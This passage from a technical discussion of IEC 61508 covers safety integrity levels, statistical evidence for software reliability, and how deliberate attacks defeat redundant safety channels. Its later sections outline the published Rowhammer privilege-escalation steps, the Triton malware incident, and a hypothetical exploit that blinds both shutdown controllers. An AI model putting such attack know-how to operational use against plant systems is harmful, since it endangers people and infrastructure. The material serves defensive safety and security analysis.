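Each SIL step stands for a tenfold reduction in dangerous failures. For the shutdown program, the extra SIL 3 practices would have to improve the allowance from one failure in 110 demands to one in 1,050. Redmill, a safety consultant, objected that the processes attached to each SIL are "value judgements" about what a reasonable claim needs. Following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the SIL, and if it did, nobody could prove it. Redmill also repeated Hamilton and Rees's warning against arguing that a system is SIL 3 because the customer wanted SIL 3 and the developer followed the SIL 3 process. Johnson, in teaching slides from the University of Glasgow, calls the reasoning circular. Developers follow a recommended process because they cannot measure the failure rate of software, but without that measurement they cannot tell whether the process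 succeeded.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. The paper gives data from a 200,000-line program developed with a SIL 1 process. Its developers found about 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. Combining that estimate with 1,060 hours of final testing gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours.

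The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours with no dangerous failure. This is consistent with Bishop's estimate, but a program that met SIL 1 would be expected to do the same, so the case against the process depends on the estimate of remaining faults. A more optimistic assumption, that 3% of failures in service are dangerous, gave an estimate of 14,000 hours, still far short of the SIL 1 band. Bishop considered the data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments, but one project at one level cannot show how much better a SIL 2 process would have done.

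Bishop's point about size is harder to answer. Good commercial practice leaves about three faults per thousand lines, so the same process might leave 3 faults in a program of a thousand lines and 3,000 in one of a million. With the project's own process, a program of 10,000 lines might have had only a 5% chance of a remaining dangerous fault, which would have been enough for SIL 1. IEC grades its techniques by SIL but not by program length, so a given list of techniques cannot correspond to one failure rate.

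Vague entries make the tables harder to defend. "Formal methods" appeared as a single technique, although the term covers hundreds, from languages for writing specifications to tools that prove properties of finished code. IEC partly addressed this in 2024 by publishing a technical specification with separate tables of mathematical and logical techniques and of the properties they assure.

### The defence of process rigour

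In its 1997 draft, the IEC warned that selecting techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. It told assessors to consider also whether the chosen methods fit together and suit the problem, and whether the developers fully understand them.

The critics also see value in SILs and prescribed processes. Redmill thought that evidence from a prescribed process usually does not prove the SIL but does increase confidence. Redmill also thought that SILs give industries common reference points, and advised using them with professional judgement. Bishop argued that going from SIL 1 to SIL 4 requires a thousandfold cut in the density of dangerous faults, and that such a hard target justifies the increasing rigour "to some degree". Developers also have to choose their methods before any operating history exists, and Redmill noted that reaching high confidence through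 testing alone would take impractically long.

These replies make a good case for the order of the levels. Inspections, branch tests and checks for race hazards find faults that a less careful developer would miss, so a SIL 3 process should usually leave fewer dangerous faults than a SIL 2 process applied to the same program. But the replies do not support the factor of ten between levels. Plant operators can rely on the process if they only need to know that their controller was carefully made. If they multiply the frequency of blocked outlets by the SIL 3 target to predict how often a vessel will burst, they are treating a judgement about working practices as a measurement.

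### Required SIL and achieved capability in the third edition

Redmill listed three meanings of "SIL 3" on a certificate: that the system's probability of dangerous failure is right for the SIL, that somebody thinks or assumes it is, or that the developers used the appropriate processes. In the third edition, IEC separates the required SIL from the achieved systematic capability more clearly. SIL 3 is then a requirement on the shutdown function, while SC 3 is the grade the controller has achieved against systematic faults. Bishop had asked for separate terms in 2005, to stop people using one label for both a failure target and a set of development methods.

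The new edition also tightens some practices. Part 1 now has separate mandatory tables of independence for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an overview by the engineering consultancy Gofore, software safety requirements must explicitly cover how the software detects and reports its own faults. For the pressure module, that would mean specifying what happens when readings stop arriving. The draft of Part 3 keeps the technique tables. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026.

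Bishop also wanted the software grade to state how many dangerous faults were likely to remain, or the probability that any did. IEC has instead kept the claim in its introduction. The operator of a plant with an SC 3 controller can still say that the shutdown function meets the SIL 3 target, but for the software's share of that target the operator relies on IEC's judgement that SC 3 practices are good enough.

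## Whether systematic failures can be given a probability

If someone could measure how often the controller's program fails, the plant's operator would not have to rely on the IEC's judgement about SC 3 practices. Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether software has a failure rate and, if it does, whether anyone can collect enough evidence to estimate it.

### A fixed bug and random inputs

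A program does the same thing every time it runs with the same inputs and stored data. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) therefore tell mechanical engineers who want a reliability figure for software that the figure is either 1 or 0. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, also does not let developers assign a program a failure rate based on the level of rigour they followed.

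Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, agree that a program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, every time. On their account, chance comes in through the inputs. If Q(d) is the probability that the next input is d, then the program's probability of failure on demand is

p = ΣQ(d), summed over every input d that the program gets wrong

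Q is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. The code determines which inputs are in the sum, and the plant determines how likely each one is.

Suppose an operator triggers the double-alarm bug about once in ten years by acknowledging two alarms within the same second, and technicians restart the controller every year, which clears the fault. The λT/2 formula for a seized valve also applies here, so the controller ignores its sensor for about 5% of the time and the shutdown fails on about one demand in 20. In a quieter plant, where this happens once in 1,000 years, the same program fails on about one demand in 2,000, so a failure probability for software is meaningful only for a given operational profile.

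Daniels and Tudor's main objection concerns stored data. They imagine a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 runs and then causes a wrong output. A tester who watched 65,535 correct runs would be very confident in the program just before it failed. Ladkin and Littlewood define a trial as the whole sequence of inputs from when the software starts in a known state until it resets. They would therefore count the 65,535 runs as a single trial, which gives almost no evidence that the program is reliable.

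The two sides disagree less than the 1-or-0 answer suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple interlock that stores nothing between uses. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that the statistics are not valid for much of the software people apply them to. The pressure module, which only compares the latest reading with 12 bar, would be a good candidate for the statistics if the alarm code could not leave its flag set.

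### Random failures with systematic causes

The boundary between random and systematic failures is also unclear for hardware. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, points out that after a chip fails, analysts may find that a wider track or denser metal at that spot would have prevented the failure. A failure that a design change would have eliminated is close to IEC's definition of a systematic one. The post suggests that "random" failures may simply be those that would need an "unpalatable design change" to prevent.

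A design mistake can also make a measured hardware failure rate useless. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, Schäbe gives the example of high voltage from a railway's power supply reaching unprotected electronics, which fail at once, whatever rate the laboratory measured.

The classification matters when a plant calculates failure rates from its own records. Suppose technicians find six jammed valves in a year and attribute four to bad grease. If they class those four as systematic and leave them out, the calculated failure rate falls by two thirds, although all six valves would have failed to close. exida has seen companies class most of their failures as systematic, and recommends counting every failure. If the plant changes the grease and that prevents jams, the rate calculated from later records will fall.

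### The 3/n rule

Suppose a tester presents the shutdown program with n demands, drawn independently from the operational profile, and it handles all of them correctly. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the sensors' clean operating hours, setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 and corresponds to 95% confidence. At that level, supporting a claimed probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

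In the two-channel shutdown system, the program's allowance at SIL 3 was about one failure in 1,050 demands. Supporting that figure takes about 3,150 demands without a failure. The plant has a real demand only every ten years, but a test rig that simulates a pressure rise every minute could run that many in just over two days. Testing could therefore check the figure in principle, while the SIL 3 practices only make it plausible.

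A function that works continuously is much harder to test, because its target is a rate per hour. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the system must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) accepted that software fails at random in a random environment. They objected only that nobody can measure failure rates as low as life-critical systems require. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that a single test system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 systems running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

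Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend line to the data and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

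Slow systems are the exception. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could be tested to the same target in 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, but a plant's shutdown function is such a system.

### What a clean run predicts

The 3/n rule gives a limit on p, but not the probability that the system will survive the next year, which is what an operator wants to know. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that probability with Bayesian statistics, updating a prior belief about the failure rate with evidence.

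They first took an observer who considers every failure rate λ equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over that belief gives

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another thousand. Its chance of surviving another million is only about one in a thousand.

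Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this observer is unrealistic, so they tried one who has some faith in the developers. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasted a thousand hours. To conclude that the requirement is met, the observer has to believe before any testing that the chance is already 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

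A good development process's track record gives only limited support for so strong a belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new program misses its target. This figure is valid only if someone checked that the ten earlier programs met their targets.

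Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years of civil aviation, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed to DO-178B or its successor that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They see the danger in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its specification required.

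That record is good evidence for the process, but it is also statistical evidence from a huge number of flying hours, the kind that Daniels and Tudor distrust. It became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers, as Littlewood and Strigini had predicted. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that people were citing their earlier argument to justify certification without numbers. They argued that nobody can show one set of practices is better than another without comparing how often the resulting systems fail.

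### Annex D and proven in use

IEC has its own version of the 3/n rule in Part 7 of IEC 61508, where Annex D gives guidance on judging existing software from its operating history. This is a "proven in use" argument, and the annex is informative, so developers do not have to follow it. In the 2010 edition, the necessary history at 95% confidence is:

| Level | Clean demands | Clean hours (continuous use) |
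|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁹ |

These figures are enough to support the strict end of each band. Ladkin and Littlewood's own tables use the lenient end, so their figures are a tenth as large. For example, 3,000 failure-free demands are enough to support 10⁻³, the upper limit of SIL 3.

Ladkin and Littlewood are much stricter about which histories count. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure. Although the number of hours looks promising, one trial of an operating system is everything that happens from switch-on to shutdown, including the relative timing of its inputs. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice, and they cannot see how anyone would show that the new use will have the same distribution of sequences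 as the old.

Yet Annex D opens by listing operating systems, compilers and library modules as particularly suitable for the method. In a mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), Ladkin took that sentence as clear proof that the annex needed revising. Ladkin and Littlewood also knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated a software failure rate to an assessor, though they thought such demonstrations should be routine.

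IEC has since changed the guidance. In 2016 it published separate criteria for software proven in use as a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1. The third edition of Part 7, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, revises Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples. Some members of the safety community have also considered a fuller IEC document on statistical evaluation. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, objected that "we know practically nothing about the reliability of software". Ladkin said few people share that view.

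### Programs written by separate teams

Testing can support a failure probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ for one program, but multiplying the probabilities for two or three programs is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider a system of three programs that vote, which fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. If each program fails independently with probability p, the system's probability of failure is about 3p². With p = 10⁻⁶ per input, that is 3 × 10⁻¹², which is too low for anyone to establish by testing the whole system.

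John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program from the same requirements, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If two typical versions had failed independently, they would have failed together about once in two million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level.

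Versions of a program can fail together because their programmers made the same mistakes in reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this would happen even if the programmers had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² of all inputs, or about 5 in 100,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

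Separate versions still help. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's later analysis of the same data, which found that three voting versions were 5 to 9 times more reliable than one. They would have been nearly 500 times more reliable if their failures had been independent.

Although later experiments can disprove independence where failures are common, they cannot establish it where failures are rare, and so cannot justify multiplying very low failure rates. Suppose two programs each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times more often than independence implies. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure.

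Engineers still assume that failures are independent, because they then need much less data. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind a BMW system that drives the car in motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000, and the engineers need a hundredth of the data that a test of the whole system would take. They chose a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner) to make independence more plausible, and present the calculation as a first analysis. The sensors could still fail together, because a child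 half hidden behind a parked car would be hard for all three to detect.

### Evidence that a program has no faults

Inspections, proofs and careful design aim to leave no bugs at all. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that these practices therefore support a probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, rather than a failure rate.

This changes the calculation for clean runs. The observer in the 1993 example gave no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose an assessor is instead 90% sure that the shutdown program is perfect, and has no firm belief about how often it fails if it is not. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor fills that gap with whatever assumption is least favourable. If an imperfect program fails with probability q, then after n clean demands the chance that the next one fails is

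0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

A large q would have caused failures in the tests and a tiny q rarely causes a failure, so the worst value is in between, at about 1/n. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next one is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of no failure in another 3,000 is at least 97%, compared with about 50% for the observer who started from ignorance. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a 2013 paper by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo as an example of combining test results with evidence of fault-freeness in this conservative way.

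Nearly all the improvement comes from the 90%. To reach that figure by the formula for development methods, an assessor who started with no prior knowledge would need to have seen eight projects out of eight produce perfect programs. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting such evidence, for example on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Littlewood and John Rushby used the same idea for systems with two channels. The first channel is an ordinary program with a tested failure probability. The second is so simple that it may well be perfect, such as a small circuit that compares the pressure with a limit. Whether the second channel is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so hard inputs cannot link it to the first channel's failures, and multiplication becomes legitimate:

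P(both fail) ≤ P(first fails) × P(second is not perfect)

If the first channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the second has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Neither probability is known for certain, so *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter explaining the method, distinguishes the real chances (aleatory probability) from what an assessor can know about them (epistemic probability).

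But an assessor's doubts about the two channels may well be connected. If the specification gives the wrong limit or closing time for both, the vessel could burst on every demand. If the chance of such an error is one in 1,000, it is 100 times the calculated 10⁻⁵.

Another approach is to count accidents over the system's whole life. If a program has ten dangerous faults and developers correct each one after its first failure, it can fail dangerously at most ten times, however long it runs. If other protection prevents 99% of those failures from causing harm, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.1. Ladkin and Littlewood cite 2013 work by Bishop that derives such limits. These limits hold only if every correction works, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

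### Conditions for statistical evidence

All of these estimates hold only if the tests represent the operational profile, the trials are independent, the system does not change, and the tester detects every failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new profiles be identical, since a small difference can hide a large risk. Some software stops doing its job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occurs on one demand in 200 at the new plant, the program will fail there at least that often, however reliable it was before. In general, the failure probability can rise by as much as the share of demands that the old profile did not contain. A claim of 10⁻³ therefore requires that share to be well below one in 1,000, and few plants know their demands that precisely. If an adversary chooses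 the inputs, there is no profile to match.

The profile also includes the environment, even parts of it that nobody thought relevant. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals. When assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. The date can matter too. Daniels and Tudor note that a program with a leap-day bug could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, about 35,000 hours, and fail the next day.

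Restarting the software before each trial is the easiest way to make the trials independent, but it can make the profile unrealistic. A tester who restarts the shutdown controller before every simulated pressure rise will never find the double-alarm bug, because restarting clears the flag. To give the bug a chance to appear, each trial would have to start with a realistic year of alarms and acknowledgements, which the rig could play back at high speed. Running many copies briefly has the same problem, because a million controllers that each run for an hour accumulate a million hours without any of them going through a year's worth of alarms.

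A change to the program, or to the hardware that runs it, restarts the count unless somebody can show that the change does not affect the evidence. This includes fixing a bug that the tests found. Repeating two days of tests after each new version is a nuisance for the plant, but if a system's evidence comes from years of use, monthly updates would mean that the evidence never covers more than a month.

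The test rig can detect every failure only if it can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. If it misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles, to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, as it would if it checked the valve against the wrong closing time, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the trustworthiness of the test equipment had become a more important source of doubt.

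## Why deliberate attack fits neither kind, and what the standards say about it

An attacker can make a shutdown channel fail just when the plant needs it. The example of the gas vessel with two channels shows how much of the failure calculation depends on nobody doing this.

### One exploit for both channels

Each channel has its own sensor, controller and valve. The calculated PFDavg was 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, assuming that 5% of each channel's dangerous failures come from causes that disable both. If the outlet blocks once in ten years, the vessel bursts about once in 220,000 years.

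Suppose both controllers run the program with the double-alarm bug and receive alarm acknowledgements over the plant's network. An attacker gets into one of the operators' computers, sets off two minor alarms on each controller and acknowledges both within the same second. The controllers stop reading their sensors. A minute later the attacker closes the outlet from the same computer and leaves the feed running.

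This exploit, meaning a method of attack that takes advantage of a particular weakness, works on the second controller because it works on the first. The common-cause share β is therefore 100% instead of 5%, and the formula becomes

PFDavg = λT/2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

which is the figure for one channel. Even that is far too optimistic. The λ in the formula still counts only seized valves, welded relays and the like, and the T/2 comes from averaging over a year in which the pressure may rise on any day. Here the pressure rises one minute after the controllers go blind, so the shutdown is certain to fail. If successful attacks happen a times per year, the expected number of bursts per year is about

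0.1 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ + a = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ + a

The attack term is the larger one once a exceeds one successful attack in 220,000 years. At one in 1,000 years, the vessel bursts more than 200 times as often as the hardware calculation predicts. No handbook lists a value for a. It depends on who wants to damage the plant and what they know, and it can rise suddenly if somebody publishes the bug.

Random failures also happen at different times in different plants. If 500 plants use this design, the chance that at least one has both channels down at a given moment is about 2%. An attacker with the exploit and access to the plants' networks could disable both channels at all 500 on the same afternoon.

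Buying the two controllers from different makers helps, but less than multiplying probabilities would suggest. Two random faults have to overlap in time, and the yearly proof test usually clears the first before the second occurs. But an attacker who finds an exploit for one controller can keep it until they find an exploit for the other.

### A systematic fault with a chosen trigger

The double-alarm bug is a systematic fault, and so are most vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit). IEC notes that a person can bring on a systematic failure by simulating its cause, which is a fair description of the attack.

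Many bugs do little harm in ordinary use because the inputs that trigger them are rare, but an attacker can choose those inputs deliberately. Suppose a controller mishandles one of the 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit message. If all values are equally likely, 30,000 test messages have less than one chance in 100,000 of exposing the bug. An attacker who has found the bug by studying the program can send that value in the first message.

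Some attacks need no fault in the program. Someone with a stolen password can log in as a maintenance engineer and switch off the shutdown function, and every device then does what its specification requires.

In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, safety engineers argued about how different this makes security. Bertrand Ricque, of the French defence company Sagem, said that safety has two dimensions, probability and consequence, which are both usually stable over a system's life, and that security has more. Ladkin answered that the consequences follow from the system's properties in the same way whether the cause is an accident or a person, so an analyst can take the fault diagram and treat the attacked events as having happened. Bishop (2015), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, agreed about the consequences but not about the causes. He argued that accidents have a fairly fixed set of causes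 with fairly constant likelihoods, whereas new forms of attack on the same system keep appearing, and their likelihood varies and is hard to quantify.

The calculation for the vessel supports both of them. Treating the attack as certain was enough to show that the second channel gives no protection against it, which is useful to know about a design, but it did not help with a.

### Whether careful development already covers security

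If most vulnerabilities are bugs, the practices that IEC prescribes against bugs ought to remove them, and there is good evidence that they would remove many. In 2022 Ladkin estimated that 90% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list for industrial control systems essentially come from a lack of strong data typing on inputs, meaning that the program does not ensure that incoming data has the expected form. At SIL 3, IEC highly recommends a restricted programming language and defensive programming, which both target this kind of mistake. Ladkin added that modern tools make the work manageable, and blamed vendors for not doing it.

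Defensive programming would also have limited the harm from the attack on the vessel. If the program had included a cut-off for missing readings, the attacker's acknowledgements would only have shut the plant down.

Safety and security work also follow the same basic steps. *A High-Level View of Safety and Cybersecurity*, a book chapter on industrial control systems, describes both as knowing what equipment you have, finding its weak points, and then strengthening, shielding or monitoring them. Both try to ensure that something will not happen, and a year without incidents is weak evidence that either has succeeded.

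The first problem is how developers look for weak points. IEC's 2010 edition of Part 3 makes testing the main way to validate software, with analysis and modelling as supplements. About a third of the nearly sixty documents that Part 3 requires concern testing, according to a count reported in the chapter. Most of that testing checks the program against its specified requirements, whereas an attacker is interested in whatever else the program will do.

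Suppose the shutdown controller has a maintenance command that holds the sensor reading at a chosen value, so that technicians can test the logic without raising the pressure. The specification requires the command to set the reading, and a test confirms that it does. The tests cover every branch, and the developer can trace every line of the command to a requirement, so the module passes at SIL 3. But nobody specified who may send the command. Tests based on the requirements therefore cannot find the fault, and coverage is still 100% because it measures only existing code, while the fault is a missing check. A security tester would start by sending the command from a computer that should not be able to send it.

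A requirement such as "no unauthorised message may change the reading" would let the safety process address this case. But somebody has to think of it first, and a test can try only a few of the enormous number of message sequences it covers. Security testers therefore feed programs random malformed data, take the compiled code apart and try to break in. This work has no natural stopping point, and two weeks without a successful break-in is evidence only about what those testers could do with the techniques known at the time.

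A formal proof is better here because it covers every message, including those nobody would think to try. But IEC merely recommends formal verification at SIL 3, and a proof covers only the properties somebody chose to prove.

Removing bugs can also reduce the risk of attack less than it reduces the rate of accidental failures. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, and a determined attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A better process that halves the number of bugs might halve the rate of accidental failures, but it reduces the attacker's chance only to 67%. The argument for SIL 3 practices, that they leave few enough bugs for failures to be rare, therefore does not carry over to attack.

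Ladkin (2019) argued in *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3* that software rated SC 3 may no longer deserve that grade once somebody exploits a vulnerability, so an assessor should ask whether it will keep the grade as well as whether it achieved it. Part 3 contained over 40 pages of software requirements, none of which explicitly addressed vulnerabilities. Ladkin drafted about 15 pages of amendments. One of the first two commenters thought the draft could be shorter, and the other thought it pointless and unnecessary.

 

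### Rowhammer

Testing and proof both assume that the hardware works correctly. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row drains and recharges it, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The memory refreshes every row about every 64 milliseconds, so the disturbance normally does no harm. But a program that reads the same rows often enough between refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to access. This effect is called Rowhammer.

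Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues published the first thorough study of Rowhammer in 2014. Mutlu recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that the group had been doing reliability research, studying what goes wrong as manufacturers shrink memory cells. They tested 129 memory modules and found the errors in 110, according to *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the study. The 2014 paper suggested that somebody could build an attack on the effect. According to the abstract of the Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), most people still treated it only as a reliability issue, apparently because the element of chance made an attack seem impractical.

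Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team, Project Zero, showed how to get round the element of chance. Their program started with no special privileges on a Linux computer and took these steps:

1. It hammered its own memory until it found a cell that flipped. Flips tend to recur in the same cells, so the program could test for a useful one in advance and ignore the rest.
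2. It gave that piece of memory back and made the operating system fill most of the remaining memory with page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use. The system was then likely to put a page table on top of the weak cell.
3. It hammered again. The flipped bit redirected an entry in the page table to another place in memory, which was probably another of the program's own page tables.
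4. It could now edit its own permissions, and so read and write all of the computer's memory. If any step failed, it could try again.

They also escaped from Native Client, a Google system that ran a program only after checking that all its instructions were safe. Native Client's designers had assumed that memory changes only when something writes to it. The attack flipped bits in instructions that had already passed the check. It could use only 13% of the possible flips, so it kept hammering until a usable one occurred.

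A safety analyst would normally count a flipped bit as a random hardware failure. Texas Instruments, for instance, bases part of its failure rates on cosmic-ray neutrons. A memory with a rate of 1,000 FIT for such flips would have one about every 114 years on average. On one vulnerable laptop, Seaborn and Dullien saw more than 25 flipped bits in a single row. By IEC's definitions, the weakness is closer to a systematic fault, since nothing has worn out and the cause lies in the memory's design. An attacker who exploits it still causes the bit flips that the hardware calculation covers, but at a rate unrelated to the calculated one.

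Diagnostic coverage has the same problem. An error-correcting memory might earn credit for detecting or repairing 99% of random bit flips, but an attacker can look for the combinations it misses. *GPUThor* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors whose memory has error correction.

Memory makers have tried to fix Rowhammer for a decade. They claimed that DDR4 chips were free of it, but Mutlu's group refuted this in 2020. Mutlu wrote in 2023 that, without mitigation, about 10,000 activations of a row could flip bits in the newest chips, orders of magnitude fewer than in the first study. *GPUBreach* (2026) extends the privilege attack to an Nvidia graphics processor common in workstations and cloud servers.

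The attacks in these papers start with the attacker running their own program on the machine. Attackers have little opportunity to do this on a shutdown controller that runs one fixed program, and much more on a computer that runs safety software beside other people's programs.

### Triton

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, have three processors that vote on every decision and are certified for safety functions up to SIL 3. The attackers got into the workstation that the plant's engineers used to program the controllers and ran malware, later named Triton, that imitated the engineers' programming software. A key switch on the front of the controller can block program changes, but it was in the position that allows them. The malware also used a flaw in the controller's firmware to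 plant the attackers' code.

The attack was discovered by accident in August 2017, when the processors failed a check that compared their copies of the program. The controllers went to their safe state and shut down the process, and investigators then found the malware. Nobody was hurt.

The certificate covered what the standard covers, which is the failure rates of the hardware, the architecture of three voting processors and the rigour with which Schneider developed the software, provided the plant followed the safety manual. All of this was still true in 2017. The controller is supposed to accept new programs, and the certificate did not cover whether somebody at the engineering workstation, or controlling it from another country, could replace the existing one.

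All three redundant processors take the same program, so one malicious download corrupts all of them, just as one exploit disabled both channels at the vessel. Comparing the processors' copies did expose the intruders, but only because the copies differed. Identical copies would presumably have passed the comparison.

Ladkin heard a senior safety engineer at a very large company tell colleagues that nobody could do anything effective about Triton. Ladkin disagreed, and the key switch supports his view. Turning it to the position that blocks changes costs nothing and would at least have seriously obstructed the attackers.

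### IEC 61508 from 1998 to 2026

The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, excluded from its scope the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging functional safety. Its clause on hazard analysis required analysts to identify hazards under fault conditions and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but did not mention malevolent action.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added a few clauses on security, which the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces. Ladkin (2017), in *Safety and Cybersecurity. Again*, fitted every clause that mentions the subject onto five slides. Part 1 requires ("shall") the hazard analysis to consider malevolent or unauthorised action. If the analysts find such action reasonably foreseeable, Part 1 recommends ("should") a security threats analysis, and if they find threats, it recommends a vulnerability analysis to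 specify security requirements. Notes refer to IEC 62443, the separate security standard for industrial control systems. Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security. Part 3 requires the safety manual to give details of any security measures that "may have been implemented", so a developer who implemented none has nothing to report.

At the gas plant, analysts following the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would have to consider someone closing the outlet on purpose. To choose a SIL, they need to know how often the pressure will rise, but the standard gives no method for estimating how often an attack will happen. If they wrote security requirements for the controllers, the developer would find no guidance in Parts 2 and 3 on how to meet them.

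IEC went further in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, its version for the process industries, published a year before Triton. The standard requires a security risk assessment and a design with the necessary resilience against the risks the assessment identifies. It also requires access protection on the interface that engineers use to change the program, and on any procedure that forces sensor inputs to a fixed value while the system stays in service. Those two requirements concern the weak points of Triton and of the imaginary maintenance command. The chapter still finds the clauses inadequate because they do not settle who should have access. It concludes that neither standard would eliminate the weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House had found at nuclear plants, such as staff charging phones from USB ports in control rooms and default passwords left in place.

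National committees submitted more than 250 comments for the third edition of IEC 61508, some of which called the treatment of security inadequate. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, Ladkin (2019), a member of the teams revising the standard, described two incompatible proposals that a task group of about 15 people was considering. Ladkin's proposal would have changed "should" to "shall" for the security analysis and required developers to formulate, fulfil and document the resulting requirements. The other would have removed every mention of security, including the one in the hazard analysis.

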